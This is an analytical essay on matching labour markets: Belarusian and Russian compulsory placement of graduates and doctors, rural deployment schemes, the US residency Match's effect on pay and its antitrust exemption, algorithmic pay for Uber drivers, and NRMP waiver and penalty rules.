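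Of the 98,000 graduates assigned to jobs in Belarus in 2024, 74.4 percent went to the state sector. Moladzbel thinks placement keeps unproductive state employers supplied with staff. That is plausible, but the state is a large employer in Belarus anyway, so the percentage would be more informative if compared with the share of other young workers who take state jobs.

The official account is more positive. On 1 August 2026 the state television channel ONT reported in *Трудоустройство по распределению* ("Employment by placement") that about 60,000 assigned graduates were starting work. They get a one-off payment equal to their last student grant, and compensation if they have to move. Employers provide housing or help with rent and appoint an experienced mentor, and public-sector employers add a monthly bonus. The 60,000 and 98,000 figures are for different years and may cover different groups,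 so they don't show that placement is shrinking.

In Brest region, 42.5 percent of graduates did not keep their first assigned job, according to Moladzbel. The figure covers only one of six regions and may include people who left after serving their full term as well as those who left early. Even so, it doesn't suggest that placement gives employers a stable workforce. Graduates who resign early must pay compensation, and Moladzbel complains that they can't find out how much they would owe until they refuse. This uncertainty may deter more people from leaving than a known penalty would, but it also prevents graduates from judging whether leaving is worth the money.

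### Russia's law on new doctors

On 17 November 2025, Vladimir Putin signed a law that returned Russia to something like compulsory service for health workers. *Tough medicine* (Aronov, 2026) reports that the law's drafters cited a shortage of 29,000 doctors and 63,000 nurses and other mid-level staff. The health ministry had also complained that about 35 percent of people who took state-funded medical degrees did not go on to work in public facilities.

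Since 1 March 2026, new graduates in most medical fields have been expected to work under a mentor for up to three years in the public insurance system, which includes most state hospitals and clinics. According to Tomsk State University's bulletin on education law (2025), people on training contracts serve this time in the job named in their contract, while others serve it in any hospital or clinic in the system. Residents' obligations depend on who paid for their place.

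| Type of residency place | Where the doctor must work | Penalty for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with an employer signed on entry | With that employer | Repay three times the cost of training |
| Other state-funded place | With an employer whose offer the resident accepts before the final assessment | Repay the cost of training |
| Fee-paying | In any hospital or clinic in the public insurance system | Repeat the initial accreditation |

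Aronov estimates that someone who trained in internal medicine at Sechenov University in Moscow under a contract signed on entry, and then refused to serve, would owe about 3.5 million roubles ($42,000). A resident who entered through the general competition would owe about a third of that.

Fee-paying doctors have much more freedom. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that they can start work without a mentor, but when their first accreditation expires, they must pass the initial accreditation again instead of the routine renewal. Sergei Leonov, head of the Russian parliament's health committee, says in a National Medical Chamber news digest for 24 to 30 November 2025 that they also choose their own workplace and can divide the period between clinics.

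Putin has said that mentorship does not mean a return to compulsory placement. That is largely true for these doctors but less convincing for state-funded residents. Still, even those residents can choose among the offers available, whereas a Soviet commission could assign a graduate to a post.

The health ministry's draft rules set the period at three years for general medicine graduates and for new specialists in fields such as oncology and neonatology, and at two years for nurses and most other specialists. The ministry proposed to halve the period, with a minimum of one year, for people who went to villages, small towns or the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies.

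The discount offers people a shorter term instead of more money, and lets them decide whether a hard post is worth it. But it also shortens the stay where staff are hardest to replace. A village needs two doctors serving 18 months each to cover the three years that one doctor would serve in a city. The draft also allowed mentors to supervise remotely, so a beginner in a village clinic might have no experienced colleague on site.

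### The first admissions under the law

The law seems to have discouraged people from taking state-funded training. In August 2026 Olga Demicheva, a doctor on Russia's presidential human rights council, listed 799 empty state-funded residency places at four leading institutions, including 198 at Sechenov and 289 at Pirogov University (Vesti, 2026). The health ministry replied that admissions had not finished and that 231 institutions had received 39,000 applications (Uchitelskaya Gazeta, 2026).

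The ministry was right that it was early, but places stay empty if applicants turn down their offers. By mid-September, 1,500 residency places at top universities were still empty despite a record number of applications, according to Euronews' *Rural posting rule leaves Russian medical schools short of students* (2026). Aronov reported in October that nearly 40 percent of the places with a contract on entry were unfilled.

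It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. Demicheva also blamed low pay, paperwork and the risk of prosecution for medical errors. Sechenov failed to fill at least 205 fee-paying places too, so graduates weren't all switching to paid training.

Some did switch, however. The Russian broadcaster BFM (2026) reported that many graduates were choosing to pay to avoid the later service. Aronov describes a Sechenov graduate with high marks who had planned to take a state-funded place in gynaecology but decided that paying was "safer". Her choice is a little odd, because a state-funded resident who refused to serve would owe roughly what a fee-payer pays, and only later. But she would have had to find a suitable offer herself before finishing, and she may not have trusted the terms to stay the same. Residents who can afford the fees can avoid this uncertainty, so the stricter obligations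 will fall mainly on those who can't.

Doctors and students had predicted some of this. In a November 2025 online poll by the medical news site Medvestnik, 73 percent of about 1,860 respondents said compulsory service was not an effective answer to the shortage, and about half thought it would discourage talented people from studying medicine (National Medical Chamber digest, 17 to 23 November 2025). Readers who disliked the law were probably more likely to answer, and most respondents were students with a personal stake in it. The government has since ordered annual monitoring that collects comments from young staff and their mentors, and the first report is due by 1 November 2026 (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026).

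### What the state can ask for in return

Governments usually justify these duties by saying that the state paid for the training. Only 8.6 percent of respondents in Medvestnik's poll chose the answer that this entitles the state to demand service, but the argument deserves more support than that. Taxpayers who fund a doctor's education can reasonably expect some benefit from it, and it seems fair for a doctor who wants to work elsewhere to repay the subsidy.

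But this supports a debt that shrinks with each year of service, not a charge of three times the cost. It also doesn't explain why people who paid their own fees should have to serve. Leonov gave a different reason for including them in mentorship, saying it guarantees that new doctors get help in their first job. If that is the purpose, a good mentor in a private clinic should do just as well.

It also matters when people accept the duty to serve. Someone who signs a contract on entering training knows the employer and the conditions, and can turn the offer down. When many people refuse, as in Russia this year, the empty places are a useful sign that the conditions are too poor for what the employer is asking. A government that requires service in return for every state-funded place loses much of this information, because people may accept a bad post only to get the training.

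### Filling a post and keeping a doctor

Compulsory service can fill unpopular posts if the state enforces it. Since 1972, Thailand has required graduates of its public medical schools to work in rural areas for three years, according to *Rural physician deployment programs in five Southeast Asian countries*, and these doctors provide much of the country's rural care.

Bangladesh also has a rural service rule but has had much more trouble applying it. *Developing effective policy strategies to retain health workers in rural Bangladesh* attributes this to repeated political interference, weak monitoring and unfair selection for further training among those who complete their service. Most trained staff still work in cities, and rural residents depend largely on health workers with little or no formal qualification. When well-connected graduates can avoid rural service, fewer posts are filled,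 and the least influential graduates end up in the places that others have refused.

Doctors who go to remote areas for a fixed term often leave when it ends. The Philippines has sent doctors to remote communities for two years at a time since 1993. *Assessment of factors influencing retention in the Philippine National Rural Physician Deployment* (Leonardia, Prytherch and colleagues, 2012) found that the programme attracted doctors for the two years, but very few then stayed on in a local government post. These doctors had chosen to go, so there is little reason to expect that people who had no choice would be more likely to stay.

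If a government sends a new doctor to a village every two years, the post is never empty, but patients there will have five doctors in ten years, and the doctor they see will on average have been there for one year. They might be better off if the post stayed empty for a while and then went to someone who stayed for eight years, depending on what they do for care in the meantime. Governments should therefore report both how many posts have a doctor and how long those doctors have been there.

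Little evidence shows what happens after compulsory service ends. *General practice workforce retention strategies*, a review of earlier reviews, found no studies of how compulsory service affects whether general practitioners stay. It did find five studies of schemes that subsidise training in return for service, with mixed results. In one Canadian study, doctors with such funding were 3.2 times less likely than others to leave an underserved area while they still owed service. That result does not show whether they stayed afterwards.

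A Japanese scheme looks more promising. It pays for a student's entire medical degree in exchange for nine years of service in their home region. More of its doctors settled in prefectures that were short of physicians, and those who went into primary care were more likely to do so. Nine years is long enough to buy a house and put children in school, so the length of service may lead people to stay. But people who commit at 18 to nine years near home may have intended to live there anyway.

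### Recruiting locally and paying more

Where students come from seems to matter a good deal in filling rural posts. *Interventions for health workforce retention in rural and remote areas* reviewed 34 studies from rich countries, covering 58,188 health workers, and found growing evidence that medical schools that favour applicants from rural areas produce more staff who stay there. All the studies were observational, so they can't show that a rural upbringing makes people stay.

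That may not matter much for this policy, because a medical school only needs to find people who are likely to stay, whatever the reason. The greater risk is that the pattern weakens as the policy expands. The rural students a school already admits may be unusually committed to going home, and the next hundred may be less so. Some may also need extra teaching if their schools prepared them badly. The first new doctors won't finish training for many years.

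Higher pay works faster, but few studies separate its effect from that of the other benefits offered with it. Indonesia offered doctors in remote areas up to twice the salary of urban doctors, and a better chance of a civil service job with subsidised specialist training. *Staffing remote rural areas in middle- and low-income countries* reports that doctors became more willing to go, especially graduates of medical schools in remoter regions. The increase was smaller among women with children. City doctors could earn so much from other work that their total income almost matched that of remote doctors, so specialist training may have attracted doctors more than the salary did. Doctors in Norway also chose hospitals for reasons besides money.

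The research on incentives is mostly American and rarely measures how they affect patients. *Interventions for supporting nurse retention in rural and remote areas* describes a review of 43 studies, 34 of which examined financial incentives in the United States. Seventeen reported how many participants stayed, but only one looked at health outcomes such as mortality.

A government can also vary payments by region. *Regulating Matching Markets with Constraints* (Matsushita, Ikegami and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for setting them. It uses existing matches to estimate how much doctors and hospitals together gain from each type of match, then calculates which taxes on popular regions or subsidies for others would bring every region within its limits on staff numbers. The estimates assume that doctors will keep choosing for the same reasons as before, so it would be wise to try a subsidy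 in a few places first.

Ordering people into unpopular posts looks cheaper than paying them extra mainly because the budget leaves out what the workers lose. Suppose a doctor would willingly go to a village for an extra $15,000 a year. A government that orders her there for three years at the ordinary salary saves $45,000, but she loses the equivalent. The total cost may be even higher, because the government may send someone who would have needed an extra $50,000 a year, whereas an open offer attracts whoever minds least.

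### What an AI system can change

Software can influence doctors' rankings before they submit them. If a doctor grew up in a small town, a recommender can show her a vacancy an hour from her parents. It can also look for a job for her partner, since a post is worth little to a doctor whose partner can't find work nearby. This would help most where doctors overlook good posts. It won't do much for a hospital with broken equipment and no colleagues to share night shifts, because most doctors would refuse to work there even if they knew all about it.

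AI can also help forecast shortages. Tver State Medical University and Yandex Cloud have built a system that identifies which specialities a region needs most, so that officials can plan how many students to admit, according to the National Medical Chamber's digest. They used data on just over 1,000 doctors and plan to add AI agents. Russia's draft list of residency specialities had 81 entries, which would leave about a dozen doctors for each on average, so forecasts for individual specialities could be quite unreliable. Better forecasts also don't increase the number of doctors, and while the whole country is short of them, an optimiser that fills posts at one clinic will often leave another short.

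Predicting who will stay in a rural post could help decide whom to invite. But if every doctor had to serve three years, their staying that long doesn't show whether they liked the post, so the developer should train the model on what they did once they were free to leave. Moladzbel wants Belarus to publish the share of graduates still in their posts after one, three and five years, which would provide some of this information.

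The same prediction becomes dangerous if officials use it to decide whom to send. The people who seem most likely to stay may be those with the fewest alternatives, such as a doctor who can't afford to repay her training. An optimiser would give her the worst posts because she couldn't refuse them. It would be safer to ask many doctors whether they would choose a village post with 20 percent more pay, one with a flat and a job for their partner, or one with a guaranteed specialist place after two years. The employer could then pay for whichever improvement attracts the most people for its cost.

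## Setting pay when workers cannot bargain

A hospital that wants more applicants can raise its salary. In an ordinary labour market, a doctor can also push the salary up by showing one hospital a better offer from another. Clearinghouses and gig platforms largely prevent this kind of bargaining. American doctors have argued for more than twenty years about whether the Match lowers residents' pay in this way, and drivers now make similar complaints about the software that prices their trips.

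### How pay can fall without collusion

Residency programmes state their pay before applicants rank them, and each normally pays all residents in the same year of training the same amount. The result of the Match binds both sides. Posner, in *Matching Markets and Labor Monopsony*, gives the example of an applicant, Anne, who prefers programme A to programme B when both pay $60,000. She would choose B if it paid $70,000, and B would gladly pay that, but neither can act on this, so Anne goes to A, which never has to respond to a higher bid.

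Bidding is even harder for larger programmes. If a programme has eight places and must pay all its residents equally, offering $10,000 more to attract one excellent applicant costs it $80,000.

The economists Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin modelled the effect on pay in *Matching and Price Competition* (2006). In a simple example of their model, two hospitals, University and County, have one post each. The doctors, Ana and Boris, care only about pay, and neither will work for less than $60,000. Both hospitals rank Ana above Boris, and having her instead of him is worth $20,000 a year to University and $10,000 to County.

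If the hospitals can bid for each doctor separately, County will offer Ana up to $10,000 more than it would pay Boris. County can hire Boris for $60,000, so University has to pay Ana at least $70,000.

In the match, each hospital posts one salary without knowing the other's, and Ana goes to whichever pays more. No fixed pair of salaries is stable. If University posted $70,000, County would give up on Ana and post $60,000, and University could then have hired her for only slightly more than $60,000. But County could easily outbid a salary that low. In equilibrium, each hospital therefore chooses its salary at random. University is equally likely to post any salary from $60,000 to $70,000, while County posts $60,000 half the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range.

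To check this, let x be the amount, in thousands of dollars, that a hospital adds to $60,000. University gets Ana with probability 1/2 + x/20, so its expected gain after paying the extra x is

20 × (1/2 + x/20) − x = 10.

University's gain is the same for every x in the range, so it has no reason to prefer one salary to another. County gets Ana with probability x/10, so its expected gain is 10 × x/10 − x = 0, whatever it posts.

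| | Separate bids, lowest competitive pay | One posted salary each, average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $70,000 | $65,833 |
| Boris | $60,000 | $61,667 |
| Total | $130,000 | $127,500 |

Total pay falls by $2,500 although the hospitals never made an agreement. Ana's pay falls and Boris's rises, so the gap between them shrinks from $10,000 to about $4,200. The hospitals don't profit in this tiny market. The whole $2,500 is lost because County hires Ana a quarter of the time, although she is worth $10,000 more at University. In the larger markets that Bulow and Levin studied, most of what doctors lose goes to the hospitals, especially the best ones.

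The model shows that posted salaries can lower pay, but not how much the Match lowers it. Each hospital in the model has only one post, and the economist Fuhito Kojima showed in 2007 that this result can fail when hospitals hire several people.

### Letting salaries vary inside the match

A clearinghouse does not need posted salaries. In *The Flexible-Salary Match* (2008), the economist Vincent Crawford proposed that hospitals and applicants rank combinations of a partner and a salary. Anne could then rank "B at $70,000" above "A at $60,000", and the computer would consider both programmes' possible salaries.

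Suppose programme A's location is worth $8,000 a year to Anne. She would then find $62,000 at A as good as B's top bid of $70,000, so A can keep her by paying slightly more than $62,000. She stays at the programme she wanted and earns about $2,000 more. The computer does the bidding in a single run, so programmes don't need to go back to making early offers or phoning candidates and giving them an hour to decide.

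This would make preference lists longer. An applicant considering 12 programmes at five possible salaries would have 60 combinations to rank. Software could rank most of them using the applicant's answers to a few questions about how much extra pay would make up for a worse location, and let the applicant correct the result.

### The lawsuit and the exemption

In May 2002, Paul Jung and other doctors brought a class action against the NRMP, the AAMC, other medical organisations and some teaching hospitals. They claimed that the Match and the sharing of salary data together restrained competition and held down pay. First-year residents then earned about $35,700, or roughly $10 an hour, according to their complaint.

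In February 2004 a federal judge dismissed some of the defendants but let the case against the NRMP, the AAMC and several hospitals proceed. One estimate put the potential damages at up to $9 billion. Medical organisations lobbied Congress, which in April added an antitrust exemption to an unrelated pensions bill without holding a hearing. Under the exemption, running or joining a residency match does not breach antitrust law, and the Match cannot be used as evidence in antitrust cases. The exemption does not permit programmes to agree on pay, but the bar on evidence makes such an agreement harder to prove.

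The judge dismissed the case that August, saying that the residents had won a significant victory and "Congress now has snatched it away". No court decided whether the Match had lowered residents' pay.

### The House investigation

The issue returned in March 2025, when a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee wrote to the NRMP and eight other organisations. It alleged that the Match prevented negotiation and that published pay surveys helped hospitals coordinate (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). At the subcommittee's hearing on 14 May, some witnesses blamed the Match for low pay and others expected disorder without it, according to AAMC's *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*.

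The Republican majority's staff on the House Judiciary Committee published an interim report, *Medical Mis-Match*, on 27 March 2026. They collected 1,580 documents and interviewed two doctors, both critical of the Match. They report that first-year residents earned an average of $66,712 in 2024, less than in 1971 after adjusting for inflation. That is about $22 an hour for a resident working 60 hours a week, 50 weeks a year. Nurse practitioners, who have not been to medical school, had a median wage of $132,050.

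The staff treat uniform pay as further evidence. The middle half of first-year residents' salaries fell within a range of $9,000, compared with more than $39,000 for nurse practitioners. Over 95 percent of hospitals paid all their new residents the same, whether they were training in family medicine or neurosurgery. But the nurse practitioners were at every stage of their careers, while the residents were all in their first year, so some of the difference would exist even without a match.

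When the University of New Mexico lost accreditation for its neurosurgery programme in 2019, its hospital hired 23 nurse practitioners and physician assistants to do the work of eight residents. According to a document the committee obtained, the replacements cost five times as much as the residents had. This suggests that the residents were paid less than their work was worth, but it doesn't show why.

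Jason Melehani, one of the doctors interviewed, said Stanford's orthopaedic surgery department wanted to offer an outstanding candidate more money, but Stanford refused because the offer would have departed from its fixed scale. The department evidently wanted to compete on pay, as Bulow and Levin would expect, but the hospital's own policy stopped it. The staff reply that Stanford could keep this policy because the Match protected it from losing people to rivals.

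### The replies and the repeal bill

Defenders of the Match say that it does not set pay. The AAMC told the subcommittee that programmes or their institutions do, and Dotson and Curtin (2026), in *Politicization of Graduate Medical Education Antitrust Exemption Obscures Real Workforce Issues*, add that the NRMP never forbids applicants to discuss pay. Curtin is the NRMP's chief operating officer. This answers the claim that residents may not negotiate, but applicants still can't use a firm offer from another hospital to get more money, which is the more important complaint.

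In a letter to the medical community, the NRMP (2025) attributed low pay to federal funding and the surplus of applicants, and predicted that repealing the exemption would not raise salaries. The surplus is a convincing explanation, because it would weaken residents' bargaining position under any system. The funding argument is less clear. The committee's staff calculate that federal support came to about $178,000 per resident or fellow in 2023, well over twice the average salary, and hospitals do not have to spend it on residents. The AAMC instead compares the $23.1 billion that teaching hospitals spend directly on training with the roughly $5 billion that Medicare contributes towards those costs. Neither calculation shows what a hospital would pay if it had to compete for residents.

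Representative Victoria Spartz reintroduced a bill to repeal the exemption in April 2025, and Senator Mike Lee introduced a companion bill a year later. The bill would leave the Match in place, according to *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). Residents could sue again, but would still have to show that the Match harmed competition. The NRMP fears that the cost of such lawsuits could lead hospitals to abandon the Match.

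Neither bill seems to have advanced. Both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters of repeal would then have to start again in the next Congress. The sponsors are Republicans, but three Democratic senators, Herb Kohl, Russ Feingold and Jeff Bingaman, also criticised the exemption on the Senate floor in 2004.

Matches in other professions lack the exemption, so courts may examine the question there first. Two pharmacy residents sued 11 hospitals, a professional society and a matching company, alleging that they had conspired to suppress wages (Becker's Hospital Review, *Pharmacy residents sue 11 hospitals, ASHP over alleged wage fixing*). A federal judge dismissed the case, at least for now, in August 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Judge Tosses Suit Over Pharmacy Match Program, For Now*). Veterinary interns and residents filed a combined complaint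 in March that also alleges suppressed wages (MLex, 2026, *Consolidated US antitrust complaint filed against association for vets, hospitals*).

### Does the Match lower pay?

Residents could earn much less than their work is worth even if hospitals bid for them freely. Suppose a resident's work is worth $100,000 a year to any hospital after the cost of training. Training at University Hospital leads to better jobs later, and doctors value it at $25,000 a year more than training at County Hospital. If competition forces County to pay the full $100,000, University can pay $75,000 and still fill its places, in effect charging its residents $25,000 a year in tuition. The gap can last because County can't easily copy University's training and University can't admit everyone who wants it.

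Nikhil Agarwal estimated this effect in *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015), using data on which family medicine residents had matched with which programmes. He found that in any competitive equilibrium, residents' pay would on average remain at least $23,000 below the value of what they produce. He concluded that the limited number of desirable places was a more likely cause of low salaries than the design of the Match.

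This makes the New Mexico comparison much weaker evidence, because residents accept low pay partly in return for training, and nurse practitioners don't. But the estimate covers one specialty and depends on a model of what residents and programmes want. It is also a minimum for the gap that would exist under competition. If the actual gap is larger, the Match could account for some of the rest.

Niederle and Roth studied the question more directly in 2003 by comparing medical fellowships that used a match with those that didn't. They found no sign that a match lowered pay, either then or in their later work on gastroenterology. Dotson and Curtin say this research has discredited the claim that the Match suppresses salaries.

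That goes too far, because hospitals usually pay by year of training, not by specialty. A fellow in a specialty without a match may be on the same pay scale as a fellow in one with a match. If the residency Match lowers the whole scale, both fellows earn less, and comparing their pay won't show the effect. The comparison does suggest that ending one specialty's match would not raise pay in that specialty if hospitals kept their scales.

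In 2010 the law professor George Priest proposed a different order of events, in which hospitals were already holding pay down before the Match existed. Because they could not or would not compete on pay, they competed by making earlier offers. On his account, this unravelling was a way around a cartel, and by ending the early offers the Match made the cartel more secure.

Roth replied in 2012 that markets unravel for other reasons too. He pointed to large law firms, which hire very early although Priest considered their market competitive. Posner thinks both were wrong about law firms, since most of them follow the pay scale of one leading firm, Cravath. Early hiring there is thus consistent with Priest's theory. But Posner also accepts Roth's point that early hiring can do harm and that a market may need rules to prevent it. His own view is that a match can make hiring more efficient while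 also helping employers hold down pay. (After writing the article, Posner helped to bring one of the veterinary lawsuits.)

Posner points out that a practising doctor earned 2.2 times as much as a resident in 1970 and 4.4 times as much in 2022. The Match was already 18 years old in 1970, so its existence alone can't explain why the ratio doubled. It may have stopped residents from sharing in the rise in doctors' pay, but other causes, such as a growing surplus of applicants, would have produced the same pattern.

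The largest estimate came from Orley Ashenfelter, an economist working for the residents in the 2002 lawsuit, who reportedly put the loss at $40,000 a year. First-year residents earned less than that at the time, so the estimate implies that their pay would have more than doubled without the Match. The published version of Ashenfelter's report is redacted and does not contain the figure, so the estimate cannot be checked.

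This evidence makes it unlikely that abolishing the Match would raise residents' pay by much on its own, but it doesn't rule out hospitals coordinating in other ways. Hospitals can see what others pay in the surveys, and internal emails might show whether they use the surveys to agree on salaries or only to keep up with each other. Posner regrets that the exemption ended the lawsuit before the residents could use such documents at trial.

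### Pay set by software

Gig platforms give workers even less influence over pay. A hospital has to publish a salary that applicants can compare, but a ride-hailing company can set a new price for every trip and give the driver seconds to accept it.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had obtained their own records from the company. In 2023 Uber brought in dynamic pricing, under which a driver's pay was no longer a fixed share of the passenger's fare. Afterwards, the company's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers' average hourly earnings, before costs and adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work.

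The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. The fall in hourly earnings could have other causes, such as more drivers competing for trips. The rise in Uber's share is stronger evidence about the pricing, because the company decides how to divide each fare.

Some drivers believe the software estimates the lowest pay each of them will accept. Veena Dubal, a law professor who has spent years doing research with drivers, calls this practice *algorithmic wage discrimination*. Suppose one driver usually accepts a certain trip for £8 and another refuses anything below £10. To get both drivers at equal pay, a company must offer £10 each, or £20 for two trips. If it can pay them differently and predicts their choices correctly, it can pay £18, with the driver who needs money more urgently getting less for the same work.

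Uber denies tailoring pay to individual drivers in this way. Binns and colleagues found that earnings became more unequal between drivers after the change, but they could not see how the algorithm set each price. Two drivers may see different offers because one is nearer to the passenger or because demand changed a minute later. A proper test would compare all offers, including declined ones, made for the same trip at the same moment to drivers in the same place. Only the company holds all those records, so a regulator would have to require access to them.

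### Comparing the remedies

The mildest remedy is to publish pay. Posted scales let workers compare jobs and protect those who are bad at negotiating, but they also let employers see and copy what their rivals pay. A clearinghouse can make copying harder by collecting each employer's binding salary privately and releasing them all at once, shortly before workers submit their rankings. Employers could still copy last year's figures. A gig platform could similarly show drivers what the passenger paid, so that they can see when the company's share goes up.

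Bidding within the match would help the strongest applicants most, and would also help unpopular programmes that are willing to pay more. But the AAMC warns that students negotiating individually might offer to work for "artificially low salaries" to secure a place, which those without family money could not afford to do. This is a real danger when applicants outnumber posts by thousands, so a flexible match should have a minimum salary, with no bids allowed below it.

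Collective bargaining suits a system of fixed scales, because a union can negotiate the scale for all of a hospital's residents without changing who works where. The share of American residents represented by unions rose from 10 percent in 2019 to 20 percent in 2023, and in a 2025 survey 27 percent said they belonged to one. The House committee's staff see this growth as a sign that the Match leaves individual residents little power, and doubt that unions can solve the problem. But unions can negotiate hours and staffing as well as pay, which matters when half of the complaint is about the length of the working week. Their main limitation is that they usually bargain with one hospital at a time, and applicants have no vote until they start work there.

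A minimum salary helps workers who have no union. If a resident's work is worth $100,000 to a hospital that pays $67,000, a minimum of $75,000 need not eliminate any jobs, since the hospital still gains from employing the resident.

A floor is harder to design for gig work, because drivers also spend time waiting for trips. New York City's rule of 2019 dealt with this by dividing the pay for each trip by the share of time that drivers had a passenger. The original rates were $0.631 a mile and $0.287 a minute, and drivers had passengers 58 percent of the time. For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the minimum was therefore

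(7.5 × 0.631 + 30 × 0.287) / 0.58 = $23.00.

Without the division it would have been $13.34. But the formula also gave companies a reason to keep idle drivers off the app, so Uber and Lyft locked some of them out at quiet times. Seattle's minimum for delivery work, which began in 2024, had a similar problem. The economists Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found that pay per delivery rose, but tips fell and regular drivers made fewer deliveries, so their monthly earnings did not increase. A city that sets a floor should therefore watch total earnings and access to work as well as the rate for each task.

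To recommend jobs well, an AI matching system may estimate how likely a worker is to accept each one, and the same estimate can indicate the lowest pay that worker would accept. The operator should keep these predictions away from whoever sets the pay, and employers should commit to a salary before they see whom the system recommends.

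## Keeping the right to refuse and to leave

Workers who cannot bargain can still protect themselves if they have somewhere else to go, which depends partly on the matching system's rules. Those rules can affect whether a worker may stay out of the system, refuse the post it assigns, leave that post later, or enter the same occupation by another route. A system can make some of these easy and others hard.

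| | Soviet placement in 1975 | The Match | A gig platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Not possible after full-time study | Allowed, but nearly all posts fill through a match | Allowed |
| Refusing an assignment | Only on narrow health or family grounds | By leaving a programme off the list beforehand | Allowed for each task, at some cost |
| Leaving the post | After three years, or earlier with the ministry's consent | After 45 days | At any time, but the rating stays behind |
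| Another route | Evening or correspondence study | Almost none | Another platform, or private customers |

The number of people who leave a system is a poor measure of how free they are to leave, because it can be low whether people are satisfied or trapped. An operator should also track how many people ask to leave, what share of them succeed, how long it takes and what it costs them in months of pay.

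### What a binding result buys

American medicine tried gentler rules before the Match. In 1945 medical organisations agreed that hospitals should not offer posts before a set date, according to the House Judiciary Committee's staff. This stopped the very early offers, but hospitals then began to demand almost immediate answers. A 1949 proposal would have given students 12 hours to consider an offer. The American Hospital Association thought that was too long, and supported the plan only after adding that no waiting period was obligatory.

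A binding match removes the reason for such pressure. If Anne matched to programme A in March and could leave for programme B in May, programme A would need a replacement when most of the good candidates already had posts. Hiring one of them would leave a gap at a third hospital. Hospitals that feared this would try to make private deals with candidates before the match, and offers would again come earlier and earlier. The commitment also protects Anne, because programme A can't drop her when a stronger candidate becomes available.

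The NRMP (2025) defends the rules on similar grounds, arguing that the Match keeps all applicants and posts available at the same time, so that nobody gains an advantage unrelated to merit.

The commitment is hard on someone whose circumstances change, or who learns something bad about a programme after the ranking deadline. Applicants therefore have to refuse programmes before the deadline, by leaving them off their lists. NRMP's *U.S. Senior Welcome Newsletter* (2026) tells them to rank only programmes they would be willing to attend, and says they have a right to see a sample contract. This works well for an applicant with 15 interviews, but leaving off either programme is too risky for an applicant with only two.

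### Waivers and the first 45 days

NRMP's *Policy Tips* (2026) gives examples of reasons the NRMP may release someone from a match, including delayed graduation, visa problems, a failed health or background check, and the programme closing. The applicant and programme can also agree to ask for a *deferral*, which delays the start by a year.

NRMP's *Waiver Policy* lets applicants ask to be released from a match because they have changed their mind about a specialty, but only if they matched to a fellowship or to an "advanced" post, which starts a year or more after the Match. They must ask by the 15 January before training begins. A student who matches in March to an ordinary post starting that summer cannot use this ground.

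An applicant may not apply elsewhere while her waiver is pending, so she has to give up one post before she can look for another. During that time, the programme may not discuss her post with anyone else.

*Program Noncompliance in the National Resident Matching Program* (Curtin and a co-author, 2019) reports that programmes requested 700 waivers between 2013 and 2017, and that the NRMP approved 643 of them, or 92 percent. But in nine cases out of ten, the programme asked because the applicant was ineligible or would not honour the match. We can therefore learn little from the approval rate about how easily an applicant can get out of a post that is still open to her.

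A resident who resigns within 45 days of starting training is presumed to have broken the rules. NRMP's *Requesting a Waiver/Deferral* lets her rebut this with evidence that she began in good faith. The same presumption applies to a programme that dismisses her in that time.

From the 46th day, the NRMP does not stop a resident from moving. Transfers are still uncommon, partly because a resident needs a vacancy at the right stage of training and most programmes have filled their places. Accreditation rules also require the new programme to obtain an evaluation from the old one, so a resident trying to escape a hostile director may depend on that director's opinion. The House Judiciary Committee's staff argue that the Match effectively prevents residents from changing jobs, but this overstates the Match's role.

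Some residents need a way out of their programmes. The committee's staff cite a 2019 survey at one Texas medical centre in which 55 percent of residents reported misconduct at work, such as physical threats or sexual harassment, mostly by faculty. The *Data Resource Book* (2025) from ACGME, which accredits residency programmes, gives the number of residents in each specialty who transfer or leave early. It would be useful to know how many others tried to transfer and failed.

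### The penalty for breaking a match

An applicant who breaks a match commitment without a waiver usually faces a one-year bar from the Match, according to The DO's *The most common NRMP Match violations students make* (2019). During that year, she cannot take a post at any participating institution, and programmes see a warning beside her name. NRMP's *Sanctions Guidelines* (2021) set out when the bar should last longer.

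| Length of the bar | Conduct |
|---|---|
| One year | Any violation of the agreement |
| Two years | Reckless or intentional disregard of the rules |
| Three years | The same, if it also disadvantaged others |
| Permanent | Gross misconduct or fraud that bears on the person's integrity |

The NRMP can reduce these penalties for mitigating circumstances. Its reviewers can also depart from the guidelines if they all agree, and they don't have to record why in their report. That makes the penalty harder to predict. Someone found to have broken the rules has ten business days to tell the NRMP that they intend to dispute the finding through arbitration, according to the NRMP's *What is the process if I am investigated for an alleged violation*.

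The House Judiciary Committee's staff reproduce one of the warnings. An applicant due to start in July 2024 emailed the programme in early March to say that she could not join it. Later that month she confirmed to the NRMP that she would not train there. The NRMP barred her from its matches and flagged her as a violator until June 2025, although the programme had almost four months to find somebody else.

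If a barred doctor could find no other work, a one-year bar would cost her 12 months' pay, which is the most that Belarus charges graduates who refuse an assignment. It would also delay by a year the point when she qualifies fully and her pay rises several times over. Yet a resident who leaves on the 46th day faces no penalty, even though the hospital may find it harder to replace her in August than in March. A smaller penalty for people who give early notice would be fairer, and would encourage them to tell the hospital while it still had time to recruit.

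The NRMP punishes programmes more lightly than applicants. From 2013 to 2017 it investigated 30 cases in which programmes had offered a post that was already taken, approached someone matched elsewhere or failed to honour a match, and it confirmed violations in 24. Curtin and a co-author explain that most programmes that break the rules get only a one-year warning flag, because barring them would reduce the number of posts for applicants. That is a sensible reason not to bar programmes, but it leaves the heavier penalty on applicants, who have fewer options. A fine paid to the applicant would punish the programme without removing any posts.

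### Closing the routes around the Match

Applicants used to have a better chance of finding a post outside the Match. An NRMP study begun in 2009 found that one resident in seven had done so, and that more than a third of programmes in participating specialties had offered such posts. From 2013 the NRMP imposed its All In Policy. According to NRMP's *November 2026 Illuminator Newsletter* (2026), a programme that registers for the Match must now try to fill all its positions through the Match or another national matching plan, unless it has an exception.

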